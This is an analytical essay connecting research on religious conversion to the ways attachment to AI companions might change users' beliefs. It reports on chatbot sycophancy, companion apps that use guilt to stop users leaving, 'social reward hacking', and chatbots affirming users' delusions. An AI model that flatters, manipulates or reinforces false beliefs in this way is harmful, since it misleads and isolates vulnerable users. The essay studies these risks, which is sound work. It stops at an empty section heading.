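People who join a group for the company and come to believe later fit the idea that bonds change belief much better than people who believe first and then join. Greil and Rudy cite J. Stillson Judah's suggestion that people could commit to Hare Krishna long before they understood or accepted its ideas. They also cite Balch, who found that active members of the UFO cult had lasting doubts about what its leaders taught, doubts that a count of members would have missed.

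The sociologist Ziad Munson described a similar sequence outside religion in *The Making of Pro-life Activists* (2008), based on interviews with Americans in the anti-abortion movement. Many had only vague views when someone they knew took them to a meeting or a protest, and some had even thought of themselves as pro-choice. They became firmly opposed to abortion while taking part.

Munson's activists show that personal contact can come before conviction on a moral question where most people have heard both sides. But other influences could also have changed their minds. Activists who have demonstrated in public have heard the movement's arguments many times and have a public position to defend, which would affect them even if they disliked everyone they marched with.

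### Comparisons with people who did not convert

A few researchers collected information about people outside the group, which Lofland and Stark had not done. Max Heirich (1977) compared converts to Catholic Pentecostalism, a movement within the Catholic Church, with a matched sample of people who had not joined. Many converts reported high levels of tension before they converted, but so did the people who had not joined, to much the same degree. Without the comparison, the tension would have looked like a cause of conversion.

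The psychiatrist Marc Galanter studied guests at a Unification Church workshop in a paper published in 1980. Greil and Rudy report that the guests scored lower on a scale of wellbeing than a matched sample of non-members. This supports the idea that tension plays a part in conversion better than most studies do, because Galanter measured wellbeing during the conversion process instead of relying on converts' memories. The guests who went on to join also had a stronger need for company and fewer ties outside the group than those who left.

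Galanter's results are what one would expect if friendship helped convert people, since a lonely guest gains more from new friends and has fewer old ones to argue with. But the effect is hard to measure, because a strong need for company could lead someone both to make friends at the workshop and to accept its teaching in order to stay. Friendship and belief would then go together even if no friend made the teaching more convincing.

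### Barker and the brainwashing dispute

In the 1970s many parents and journalists, and some psychiatrists, had a simpler explanation. They believed that cults brainwashed recruits, using special psychological techniques to overcome their will. In *The Convert as a Social Type*, Snow and Machalek (1983) describe a parent at an anti-cult rally in Dallas who said that you could recognise brainwashed people by their eyes, but they found little scientific basis for such signs.

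Eileen Barker, a British sociologist, examined the claim in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), based on nearly seven years of research on the Unification Church. She attended its workshops and questioned members, former members, their families, guests who had decided against joining, and people from similar backgrounds who had no connection with the church. She found no evidence that the church kidnapped or confined anyone. Guests were free to leave, got enough sleep and did little chanting, and the lectures did not put them in a trance.

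Most of those who joined later left, according to Barker's counts, which the economist Laurence Iannaccone summarised in *The Market for Martyrs* (2006). Of the people who attended a two-day retreat, fewer than 25% joined for more than a week and 5% were full-time members a year later. If the first figure was close to 25%, about four in five of those who joined had left within the year. Of everyone who had visited one of the church's centres at least once, fewer than one in 200 were still in the movement two years later.

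These numbers are the core of Barker's argument against the brainwashing explanation. A technique that overcomes the will should work on most people, and its converts should be unable to leave. Nearly everyone who heard the lectures at the retreats either declined to join or left without being rescued. An explanation of conversion also has to account for why some guests stayed while others who attended the same weekend went home. In earlier work on British members, Barker had found that converts differed from guests who did not join in several ways of thinking and feeling.

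The low rates rule out an irresistible technique, but they do not rule out influence, since a method that persuades only one guest in twenty still influences that guest. A friendly weekend was evidently not enough to persuade most people, which limits what anyone can claim about the effect of friendship. Most of the people it did persuade later changed their minds.

Greil and Rudy accept that groups put pressure on recruits, but deny that this pressure is special. In their view, people learn to see the world as their new companions see it, much as they do in any organisation that tries to change its members. They had found the same process in Alcoholics Anonymous. This makes the conversion studies more useful for other subjects, because a process that depends on ordinary company might work wherever people find company.

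Social bonds may matter even more for staying converted than for converting. Snow and Machalek compare two eighteenth-century preachers, George Whitefield and John Wesley. Whitefield spoke to crowds and moved on, while Wesley organized the people he had stirred into small groups that met regularly, and would not preach where he couldn't form them. Late in life, Whitefield admitted that Wesley had been wise and that his own followers were "a rope of sand". He blamed his method, but the two men also differed in doctrine, so the comparison isn't clean.

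### Converts' memories

Most of these studies, like Lofland and Stark's, depend on what converts said afterwards. Snow and Machalek regard rewriting one's life story as a defining mark of a convert. A 16-year-old girl in Nichiren Shoshu said that she used to think about nothing but weekends, her boyfriend and getting high, and that she had been "really a bum". She may have been happy at the time. Snow and Machalek think that converts sincerely interpret old events by new standards and sometimes exaggerate or invent events to fit, but they do not accuse converts of lying.

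The group also teaches its members how to describe their conversion. McKinnon cites research by James Beckford on Jehovah's Witnesses, who describe slowly recognising the truth, with their organisation, the Watchtower Society, playing the main role. Neo-pagans in a later study tended to say they had been pagan all along, though most had once been active in another religion. A former member who now believes the group tricked her will pick out different events from the same months, so her account of brainwashing needs to be read as carefully as a member's account of enlightenment.

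As with Lofland and Stark's study, this objection weakens the evidence on bonds less than the evidence on tension and turning points. McKinnon, who presses the objection hardest, accepts that later research has largely confirmed that most converts knew someone in the group and heard its message with that person before they converted. But converts' memories cannot establish why the message convinced them, which is the question relational persuasion is about.

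### Likeness between friends

Even a perfect record of who knew whom would leave the problem of homophily, people's tendency to befriend others like themselves. The statisticians Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas showed in 2011 that this problem is worse than many researchers had assumed. When the similarities are unmeasured and also affect what people later do, ordinary observations of a network can't separate influence from homophily.

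Knowing which friend changed first does not show that one influenced the other. Suppose Ruth and Len became friends partly because they both distrust gadgets, and Len distrusts them a little more. He unplugs his router in November and she unplugs hers in April. An observer who tracked many such pairs would find that one friend's behaviour predicts the other's some months later, even if the friends never discussed routers.

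The same goes for a Mormon and the friend who follows her into the church, and for the 58% of Nichiren Shoshu converts whom friends recruited. Relatives recruited another 24%, and although people do not choose their relatives, families share an upbringing and often a temperament. Most of the converts Snow and Phillips studied had not previously been religious seekers, so likeness in religion was probably not the main reason. But friends can also share a liking for novelty or a dislike of being alone, and either might draw both of them to a chanting group.

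Researchers could avoid this problem if they measured every trait that affects both friendship and belief, or if friendships formed at random. None of the conversion studies met either condition. Matched comparison groups like Heirich's help only with traits that the researchers thought to measure.

### Converts who seek and choose

By the late 1970s some sociologists, including Lofland, thought this research portrayed converts as too passive. Roger Straus described seekers who set out to change themselves and used groups to do so. There is plenty of evidence of such people. In an occult group that its researcher called the Church of the Sun, two-thirds of members had read at least one book on the occult before they came across the group. James Downton found that followers of the Divine Light Mission had searched quite casually and converted gradually.

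People also seem to choose teachings that let them keep much of what they already believe. Stark gives the example of a young Christian deciding between the Mormons and Hare Krishna. The Mormons offer a book to add to the Bible, whereas Hare Krishna offers one to replace it. He argues that this is why most converts from a Christian background choose the Mormons. It is also a reason not to attribute conversion entirely to friendship, since a Christian with a Mormon friend would have to give up fewer beliefs to convert than one with a Hare Krishna friend.

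Snow and Phillips grant that most converts were interested before they joined, but argue that interest does not explain how chanting became the centre of someone's life, or why that person chose it over the many other teachings available. They attribute this to the time recruits spent with members. This explanation seems right but incomplete, because the recruits still chose to spend that time.

The two views can therefore both be correct about the same person, but they differ on what would have happened had she not met the group. If converts mainly use groups to change themselves, she would have found another group and adopted some equally unusual belief. If friendships were the main cause of her conversion, she might have kept her existing beliefs. No study followed seekers who happened to make no friends.

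### What the studies support together

Jindra (2021), in *Religious Conversion and Spiritual Transformation in Sociology and Social Work*, writes that when sociologists explain conversion, they still put more weight on friends, relatives and colleagues than on personal crises, while psychologists put more weight on crises. The sociologists have good grounds for their view. Researchers have found the link between bonds and conversion in groups with very different teachings, and the evidence for it rests partly on facts that others can check. The evidence for crises comes mostly from converts' memories, and in Heirich's study people who never converted reported much the same troubles.

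At most, these studies support the claim that a bond with a member often comes before belief, and probably makes someone already open to a group's teaching more likely to join, accept the teaching and keep believing it. The causal effect is uncertain because the friendships were not randomly assigned. The studies also can't separate the effect of giving a friend's words more weight from the effect of spending more hours listening to them. In Barker's counts, where the outcome was best recorded, most people who went to a retreat did not join.

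## How attachment to an AI could change beliefs in theory

The conversion studies show that friendship often comes before belief, but they don't establish how one could lead to the other. A bond could change beliefs in at least four ways: it can make people trust what they hear, make them reluctant to disagree, bring daily contact in which one party explains events to the other, and weaken ties to people who would have objected. Only trust and reluctance to disagree can produce relational persuasion in the strict sense, because daily contact and the loss of critics change which words a person hears.

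Suppose Ruth had never met Len and had spent the winter talking to a companion chatbot that kept blaming her router for her bad nights.

### Trust in the source

The chatbot remembers that Ruth's mother is ill and asks how she is doing. Ruth comes to feel that it is on her side. She begins to rely on it for questions that require knowledge as well as goodwill, such as whether radio waves disturb sleep. When it says her router is disturbing her sleep, she takes the claim more seriously than if she had read it on a website.

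The doubtful step is inferring that an AI is knowledgeable because it seems kind. Carl Hovland's group at Yale, whose work in the early 1950s shaped the study of persuasion, divided credibility into expertise and trustworthiness. Expertise is the ability to give correct information, and trustworthiness is the wish to inform people instead of using them. Crano and Riffat explain in *The Demise of Trust* that a source usually needs both. Ruth's bond with the AI is at most evidence of its trustworthiness, though she may not distinguish the two.

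Credible sources usually persuade people more, as Pornpitakpan's *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004) concluded from five decades of research, although credibility can backfire under some conditions. *The Effects of Source Credibility* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) pooled 54 sets of data from experiments that attributed a message to either a credible or a non-credible source. The credible source's advantage immediately after the message was 0.35 or 0.42 standard deviations, depending on the statistical method, according to the summary in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*. These experiments resemble the counterfactual test for relational persuasion, but they varied credibility rather than affection.

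Kumkale and colleagues also found that people relied on a source's credibility, because they couldn't or wouldn't think hard about the message, only when they had no prior opinion and couldn't form one from the message. The effect faded quickly. Trust in a chatbot might therefore sway Ruth most on questions she has never considered, such as a dispute between two distant countries, and less on abortion. But in a 1968 experiment that Crano and Riffat describe, highly credible sources changed people's attitudes more when the message was further from their existing view, while moderately credible sources lost influence once the gap became too wide. If that holds for chatbots, moderate trust might be enough to persuade Ruth of a theory about routers, but not one about the return of Eden.

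There is less direct evidence that liking has the same effect. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people took advice more readily from those they felt close to and resembled. The nearest human parallel to a bond with a chatbot is probably a viewer's parasocial bond with a media figure. Tukachinsky, Walter and Saucier combined 120 studies of such bonds and found that stronger bonds were associated with more persuasion. Stronger bonds were also associated with greater similarity between the viewer and the media figure, so similarity could explain part of the link.

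The same meta-analysis compared lasting parasocial relationships with the feeling of contact a viewer has during a single programme. The two did not differ in their effects on persuasion. If chatbots work the same way, one friendly conversation might have much of the persuasive effect of a long attachment.

*COVID-19 messages in sponsored social media posts*, a study of influencers, found that followers rated an influencer as more credible and liked the post more when they already had a strong tie to the influencer and the sponsor suited that influencer. This is what we would expect if a bond influences people through trust, but followers can like a post about COVID-19 without believing it.

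An AI's perceived expertise may influence users' beliefs more than their closeness to it does. In *Technological folie à deux*, a paper on chatbots and mental illness, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that there is little direct evidence that seeing a chatbot as human-like makes people easier to influence. They cite a study in which how much people changed their answers to general-knowledge questions was better predicted by how intelligent they thought a chatbot was than by how conscious they thought it was.

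### The cost of disagreeing

Ruth looks forward to her evening conversations and doesn't want to spoil one by calling the router theory silly. She replies "maybe" and avoids looking up the evidence because she might then have to argue. After agreeing a few times, she grows uncomfortable saying something she doesn't believe, and she eases the discomfort by starting to believe it.

The last step is the least certain, since people can agree, or even follow advice, just to avoid conflict. Kirk and colleagues suggest that users may feel indebted to an AI or want to please it, as they might with a person. But the human research they cite mostly concerns whether people take advice, not whether they believe it.

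As far as anyone knows, Ruth can't hurt a chatbot's feelings, and she can always start a new conversation. Dohnány and colleagues add that chatbots tend to abandon their position too easily when a user challenges it. Disagreeing with a chatbot should therefore be much easier for Ruth than disagreeing with Len.

Some companion products may make it harder for users to disagree with them. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* summarises a 2026 paper by Julian De Freitas, who argues that companions appear to need care as well as give it, so users can feel responsible for the companions' feelings. An audit of five companion platforms found that all of them used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave, for example by making them feel guilty. A product that acts hurt when a user says goodbye might also act hurt when the user disagrees, but the audit did not test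 that.

### Daily explanations and missing critics

Daily contact could change Ruth's beliefs even if she gave the chatbot no special trust. When she reports a bad night, the chatbot replies that her router was on. When she reports a good one, it points out that she had left her phone downstairs. After a month she remembers thirty nights that seem to support the theory, although the chatbot used the theory to interpret each one. By then she blames the router for a bad night before she opens the app. Miss Lee's followers similarly learned to explain quarrels and the weather as the work of spirits.

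Ruth may gradually stop hearing objections to her belief. She used to tell her sister about her sleep, but now she has already discussed it with the AI by breakfast. Her sister would have pointed out that Ruth slept badly before she owned a router. The sisters can remain close without ever having this conversation, just as the German convert stayed devoted to his mother but did not write to her about the group.

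Attachment to AI could also reduce the time people spend with others. Kirk and colleagues cite evidence that loneliness or poor relationships often come before strong attachment to AI, and warn of a cycle in which reliance on AI then displaces human company. What chatbots tell users may contribute. Kaffee and colleagues tested four models from 2025 or slightly earlier for behaviours that strengthen companionship, including presenting the AI as better than human company. In all four models, these behaviours were more common overall than setting boundaries.

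### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives a way to estimate how much each of these influences could matter. Ruth starts by giving the router theory a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4 (0.25). She should multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the source is to make the claim if it is true than if it is false. If the new odds are *x*, the new probability is *x* ÷ (1 + *x*).

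| What Ruth hears | Her new odds | Her new belief |
|---|---|---|
| One assertion, ratio 1.5 | 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 | 27% |
| One assertion, ratio 9 | 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 | 69% |
| Five assertions, ratio 1.5, treated as independent | 0.25 × 1.5⁵ = 1.90 | 66% |
| The same five, and two friends who disagree | 0.25 × 1.5⁵ ÷ 1.5² = 0.84 | 46% |
| Any number of assertions from a chatbot that would agree with anything | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 | 20% |

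If Ruth trusts the chatbot at 9 to 1 instead of 1.5 to 1, a single sentence from it moves her belief 42 percentage points further. If she trusts it that much because of the bond, the extra shift is relational persuasion. That shift would be justified only if the chatbot were that reliable about routers.

Five weakly trusted assertions move her almost as far, but only because she mistakenly counts each time the chatbot repeats itself as new evidence. This takes her to 66%, and her two friends' objections then bring her down to 46%. Without the friends, she ends up thinking the theory is probably true. If she counted the five assertions as one, she would reach only 27%, and her friends would then bring her down to 14%.

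The table has no row for what Ruth might lose by disagreeing, because that is a motive rather than evidence. It could still affect the result, for instance by making her reluctant to ask her friends.

The last row describes extreme sycophancy, where the chatbot would agree with Ruth's suggestion that the router is to blame whether or not it is true. Its agreement is not evidence, so she should stay at 20% no matter how often it agrees. If she instead treats its agreement as 9 to 1 evidence for her suggestion, she moves to 69%.

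Real chatbots are sycophantic only some of the time, which makes their agreement harder to discount. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who begins undecided between a true and a false claim and talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds. In each round she gives an opinion, and the chatbot replies with a piece of evidence chosen either at random or to support her. When it tries to support her, it may make the evidence up.

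If the simulated user believed the chatbot was impartial, a higher share of sycophantic replies made her more likely to become 99% sure of the false claim. When every reply was sycophantic, this happened in half of the conversations. A user who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic did much better. When every reply was sycophantic, she learned to ignore the replies and her belief stayed near where it started, as the last row of the table shows. But when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, even she was more likely to be badly misled than if the chatbot had been impartial.

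Restricting the chatbot to true facts did not stop it from misleading users, because it could still pick the facts that suited the user. It misled informed users even more than a chatbot that made things up, presumably because selective use of facts is harder to notice than invention. The simulated users had no feelings about the chatbot, so these results show that sycophancy can mislead even an unattached person who reasons perfectly, but not what attachment would add.

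### Lofland and Stark's conditions applied to AI

Use of AI resembles Lofland and Stark's account of conversion in some respects, but it does not clearly meet all seven of their conditions.

| Condition | What is known about AI use | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tension | Distressed and lonely people are likelier to seek support from AI | Matches for some users |
| Religious outlook | Surveys have asked about topics of conversation, not about how users explain their problems | Unknown |
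| Seekership | About a quarter of American companion users have explored spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs with AI | Matches for a minority |
| Turning point | People might well turn to AI after a move or a divorce, but usage surveys don't show how often | Unknown |
| Bond with a member | Some users form a bond, but with software that belongs to no group | Matches in part |
| Weak ties outside | Loneliness often comes before attachment, but attachment may or may not weaken other ties | Unknown |
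| Intensive interaction | AI is available all day, but few people use it daily for company, and it offers no household of believers | Fails for most users, matches in part for a few |

Later research gave the most support to the bond and intensive interaction, so those two rows matter most. An AI can supply a relationship and hours of conversation, but neither comes with a group of committed believers.

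### Where the comparison breaks down

Miss Lee's total converts lived with fellow believers, while Ruth's chatbot gives her nobody to live with and no strangers to recruit. She can stop believing in the router theory without losing any friends, whereas the student who left Miss Lee's group had to give up everyone he had met there. Agreement among several people is also better evidence than a single opinion, if they reached their views separately. This comparison suggests that AI might produce something like verbal converts but would have difficulty producing total ones.

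A general chatbot usually has no fixed doctrine like Mr. Chang's for users to convert to, and it may give different users different answers about spirits. Even if bonds with AI changed many people's beliefs, they might change them in different directions without producing a movement.

Sycophancy may be the most important difference. Miss Lee kept answering Lester's objections, but a chatbot that agrees too readily would have praised them. The more a chatbot agrees with its users, the less it can convert them to a new belief, although it can make them surer of what they already believe.

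Users also know that a chatbot is artificial. This should weaken a bond's influence if they conclude that the chatbot's warmth shows nothing about its intentions. Kirk and colleagues reply that a perceived relationship can affect a person whether or not the AI feels anything. Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, similarly argues that people can treat a chatbot as if it were another person while knowing that it isn't. This knowledge might even make the chatbot more persuasive. People distrust a source that stands to gain from their agreement, and a chatbot may seem to have nothing to gain, although the company behind it wants customers. Experiments could test how far knowing that a chatbot is artificial protects people.

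### What a chatbot has that a recruiter lacks

Miss Lee had to live close to her converts to see them every day, but a chatbot can talk to Ruth at three in the morning, when she is awake worrying about her sleep, and to a million other people at the same time. Osler, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, compares AI with cults and communities of conspiracy theorists. Someone with a strange belief has to look for such a group, while a chatbot is already on their phone and tends to agree with them.

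Memory may strengthen a user's bond with a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues name three features that close human relationships tend to share: each person's behaviour affects the other, neither person is replaceable, and past interactions influence later ones. These features are weak in a relationship with a chatbot that retains nothing from one day to the next. If the chatbot stores what a user said about her mother's illness, the relationship has a history, and after a year the chatbot has details about her that a new one would lack.

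Memory could also make individual arguments more persuasive. In *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026) propose the Knowledge-based Persuasion Model. In this model, the information a system has about itself, the user and the situation shapes how it argues. How it argues affects what the user thinks of the system and the message, and those two attitudes together determine whether the user is persuaded.

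In a first test of the model, 113 people discussed choices about fitness, nutrition and investment with a chatbot built on GPT-4. They followed its advice more when it had information about them or about the choice, mainly because they thought better of the chatbot and, in turn, of its message. Instructing the chatbot to be outgoing and assertive made no clear difference, although the study was small and the instructions may have been too weak. If the result holds up, a companion's knowledge of its user may matter more than its personality. But these were brief exchanges about practical decisions, whereas Ruth has been talking to her chatbot all winter.

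The largest difference is probably that one company can control the chatbots that millions of people are attached to. Ruth's human friends hold different opinions and make different mistakes, so some of them will correct the others. A company that retrains its model can change what millions of companions tell their users in the same week. Even a small effect would then matter. Suppose 10 million people are attached to one company's chatbot, and it leads one in 200 of them to adopt a new belief. That is 50,000 people, several hundred times as many as Miss Lee's group had at the end of 1964.

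This can all happen without the operator intending it. Kirk and colleagues use the term "social reward hacking" for cases in which an AI uses social cues to gain short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, in ways that harm the user's wellbeing. If talking about routers keeps Ruth chatting, training the AI to prolong conversations could make it bring them up more often, without anyone at the company choosing the topic.

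This is part of their case for "socioaffective alignment". Alignment usually means making an AI pursue human goals, and researchers often assume that those goals stay fixed while the AI learns them. In a long relationship, the AI may change what the user wants and how she judges the AI. Ruth might give her chatbot top marks for advice that she would have thought ridiculous six months earlier. Her approval would then be poor evidence that the chatbot had served her well. Kirk and colleagues therefore want developers to assess an AI by how it affects a person over time as well as by its individual replies.

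### Adopting, hardening and drifting

Attachment to an AI could change a user's beliefs in three ways. The user might adopt the AI's view, become surer of their own, or end up with a belief that neither started with.

Adoption is the closest to conversion. Ruth doubts that routers matter, the chatbot consistently claims that they do, and she comes to agree. This requires the chatbot to keep to a position that differs from hers, because of either its training or an operator's instructions. Trust and the downsides of disagreeing both make adoption more likely.

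In hardening, Ruth already suspects her router, and the chatbot agrees with her until she is certain. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, worked out that when an AI picks examples to fit a user's guess and she takes them for independent evidence, she becomes ever more confident in the guess she started with. The average belief across many such users does not change, however, because those who guessed wrong become surer as well as those who guessed right. A researcher who compared only averages would therefore miss the effect.

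In an experiment to test this, 557 people had to work out the rule behind number sequences such as 2-4-6. The rule was that all the numbers were even, but people tend to guess a narrower one, such as numbers that go up by two. Of those who saw random even-number sequences, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used a chatbot with its ordinary settings. The chatbot also inflated people's confidence about as much as one instructed to confirm their guesses. The median participant finished in 5.4 minutes, so attachment can hardly have played a part.

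It is harder to recognise when a user and a chatbot drift into a belief together. Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot in November whether her router affects her sleep, and it suggests that she may be unusually sensitive. She recalls that she could always feel a storm coming, and the chatbot treats this as a rare gift. By spring they are discussing what her body can detect that scientific instruments cannot, a theory that neither of them started with. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a similar pattern in real conversations, in which chatbots often rephrased a user's idea, extended it and told the user how important it was.

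Osler argues that in such cases the person and the AI build the false belief together. She distinguishes these from simpler cases in which the AI introduces a mistake, for example by "reminding" a user of a museum that does not exist. In her account, a chatbot is both a tool for developing a thought and a companion that seems to confirm it. Her main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021 after he and a Replika companion had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Psychiatric literature suggests that people seldom act on their delusions, and Osler speculates that the companion's affirmation may have helped Chail act on his. But he had psychosis, and nobody can know what he would have done without the chatbot.

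She doubts that better fact-checking would solve the problem, because a chatbot depends on users' own accounts of their lives and can't check, for example, whether a user named Ruth felt a storm coming in 1994.

Dohnány and colleagues describe drift as a feedback loop. The user states a belief, the chatbot affirms it, and the user brings the strengthened belief back into the conversation, where it shapes later replies. Meanwhile, the bond may deepen, and the user may see less of the people who could contradict her. Dohnány and colleagues tested part of this idea by having one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a user with some degree of paranoia and another play the chatbot. Over ten turns, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. The test shows how that model responds to paranoid messages, but not how a person would respond to its replies.

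*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from real users. It analysed more than 390,000 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had shown delusional thinking. A statistical model in which user and chatbot influence each other fitted the messages much better than one in which the chatbot only echoes the user. A delusional message from the user had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot's replies, while the chatbot's messages had a weaker but longer-lasting effect on the user. The largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, which suggests that once a chatbot had endorsed a delusion, it tended to continue.

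An analysis of which messages came first cannot prove that the earlier ones caused what followed, and many of the logs came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. The results are consistent with people and chatbots drifting into false beliefs together, but because the model didn't include any measure of attachment, they can't show whether people who were fond of the chatbot drifted further.

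## Trials that follow attachment to AI over weeks

In two trials in the spring of 2025, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned chatbots that behave like friends to 3,534 British adults. They asked the participants about their feelings and beliefs.

In the longer trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 finished. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single session and were due to answer a follow-up survey about a month later. Each trial randomly assigned how warm a participant's chatbot was, whether they discussed their own wellbeing or UK policy with it, and whether it received notes on their earlier conversations. People were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other, so comparing a month of conversations with a single one is less reliable than comparing groups within a trial.

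### Setting the warmth of a chatbot

People usually make a chatbot warmer by giving it a written instruction to be friendly, which a user can often undo by asking it to stop. Kirk and colleagues instead used a steering vector to alter the calculations inside the model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1.

A language model passes text through a series of layers. At each layer it represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer. If *a* stands for the activations and *v* for the steering vector, the model carries on from

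*a* + λ*v*

where λ (lambda) sets the dose. At λ = 1 the model gets the full vector, at λ = 0 it behaves as usual, and at λ = −1 it gets the opposite of the vector.

To find *v*, the researchers had language models write about 16,000 pairs of replies, one written to build a relationship with the user and the other to avoid one. They then adjusted *v* until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the distant ones more likely. If Ruth mentioned a bad night, the model might reply at λ = 1 that it had been worrying about her, and at λ = −1 it might list common causes of poor sleep.

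Each participant talked to a model at one of five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. In a preliminary study, 297 people found that the replies grew steadily warmer as the dose rose, with little loss of coherence. The vector was also hard to override. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, warmth changed by about four points on a ten-point scale in models that relied on written instructions, but by less than a quarter of a point in the steered model. This test used slightly stronger doses than the trials did.

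As a side effect of the vector, the model's score on tests of sycophancy rose from 36.9% to 88.6% as λ rose from −1.5 to 1.5. People with a warmer chatbot therefore also had one that was more likely to agree with them, and either trait could have changed what they believed.

### Less enjoyment and more attachment

Most of the results compare the two warm versions (λ of 0.5 and 1) with the two cold ones. The cold versions were deliberately distant, so the differences are probably larger than they would be between a friendly chatbot and an ordinary one.

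| Rating, from 0 to 100 | Warm versions compared with cold ones | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.40 points higher | The lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference | The gap barely changed |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.04 points higher | Rose for all versions, faster for warmer ones |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.34 points higher | Fell for all versions, faster for warmer ones |
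| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | 14.48 points higher | The gap barely changed after the first week |

People enjoyed the warm chatbots much more at first and then grew used to them, while those with cold chatbots slowly came to like theirs. Sadness at parting, the trial's main marker of attachment, rose even as people enjoyed the warm versions less. Kirk and colleagues point out that novelty also wears off in human relationships, but that healthy ones deepen as it does, whereas the trial's participants felt less understood each week.

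Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. The study was also ending, and it had paid them £12 an hour and 93% of them said they had enjoyed it. That could explain some of the rise, but not the gap between the warm and cold versions of the chatbot, because the study was ending for everyone.

Attachment peaked at a warmth setting of λ = 0.5 and was lower at λ = 1, perhaps because a machine that claims a rich emotional life puts people off. The typical commercial model of 2025 was about as warm as the steered model at λ = 0.28, fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment.

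Participants can easily exaggerate ratings of sadness, so the researchers also tested whether they would spend time saying goodbye to the AI. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye or finish at once, for the same pay. In the month-long trial, 44% chose to say goodbye, and their average sadness rating was 65.6, compared with 35.9 for those who left. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session.

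The goodbyes are weaker evidence about warmth, because the rate of goodbyes did not clearly differ between the warm and cold versions overall. People said goodbye most often to the moderately warm version, but also fairly often to the coldest one. Some may have done so out of curiosity or politeness. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

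Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who became sadder about parting from the chatbot over the month while enjoying it less, which they regard as a possible sign of dependency. They found this pattern in 23% of participants, but they counted changes of any size, so that figure would include anyone who became very slightly sadder and enjoyed it very slightly less. A warm chatbot produced about one extra case for every 23 people, compared with a cold one. A warm chatbot that held emotional conversations produced about one for every 11, compared with a cold one that discussed policy. On average, a month with a warm chatbot made no detectable difference to loneliness, depression or general wellbeing.

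### Belief that AI is conscious

After the last conversation, participants answered five questions about AI assistants in general: whether they are really conscious, have feelings, are aware of their own existence, get upset when insulted, and are pleased when thanked. Most participants still doubted that they do. But those who had talked to warm versions scored 4.93 points higher out of 100 than those who had talked to cold ones. On a separate question about how conscious AI seems, the gap was 11.01 points. In the single-session trial, the gap in belief was 0.88 points, which could easily be due to chance.

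Of the published results from these trials, this one comes closest to showing that a bond changed a belief. Participants did not choose their chatbots, so a preference for chatbots similar to themselves (homophily) cannot explain the difference. The warm versions raised both attachment and belief, and the belief was about AI in general, not just the chatbot they had talked to.

It falls short because the two groups did not hear the same words. Someone who has spent a month hearing a chatbot describe its delights and worries has heard a lot of testimony on the question in the survey. That testimony may be poor evidence, but it could sway even a person who felt no affection for the chatbot. Sycophancy could add to this, because a participant who wondered aloud whether the chatbot had feelings was more likely to hear agreement from a warm version.

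The results across the five doses also suggest that attachment was not the main cause of belief in AI consciousness. Attachment was lower at λ = 1 than at λ = 0.5, whereas the belief rose linearly across the doses. If attachment had been the main cause, the belief should have dipped at λ = 1 too. The steady rise fits better with people responding to how much the chatbot talked about its feelings. This isn't conclusive, because a trial of this size could miss a small dip.

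Kirk and colleagues conclude that it takes repeated conversations to change what people believe about AI in general, but the timing of the surveys makes this uncertain. People in the month-long trial answered the questions on the day of their last conversation, while people in the single-conversation trial answered them about a month afterward. A single warm conversation might change the belief for only a few days, and the effect of twenty conversations might also fade.

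### Opinions on policy and morality

The month-long trial also collected data on whether a warm chatbot can change people's minds about subjects other than AI, such as a tax. Half of the participants spent the month discussing UK policy. They picked from 25 topics based on opinion polls, and the chatbot argued in favour of each proposal. Before and after every conversation, they rated how far they supported the proposal and how well informed they felt, which produced roughly 19,000 pairs of answers.

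The trial also included a weekly discussion of a moral dilemma and another about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity, both designed to measure influence. Kirk and colleagues did not report the policy ratings, and they left the moral and charity tasks for a separate paper.

Even a clear effect of warmth on policy views would not show that a bond caused it. Suppose support for a proposal rose by 5 points after a conversation with a cold chatbot and by 8 after one with a warm chatbot. The steering vector would have caused the extra 3 points, but not necessarily by creating a bond, because a warm chatbot also words its arguments differently and may concede sooner when someone objects.

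Comparing weeks could help separate the effect of a bond from the effect of the chatbot's manner. On the first Monday nobody has a bond with the chatbot, so any advantage it has that day must come from its manner. If the advantage then grew from 3 points to 6 over the month, the growth would be better evidence that a bond contributes. The chatbot's influence should grow if it depends on users' reluctance to lose the chatbot, since sadness at parting grew, but should shrink if it depends on their feeling understood.

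### Memory and personal details

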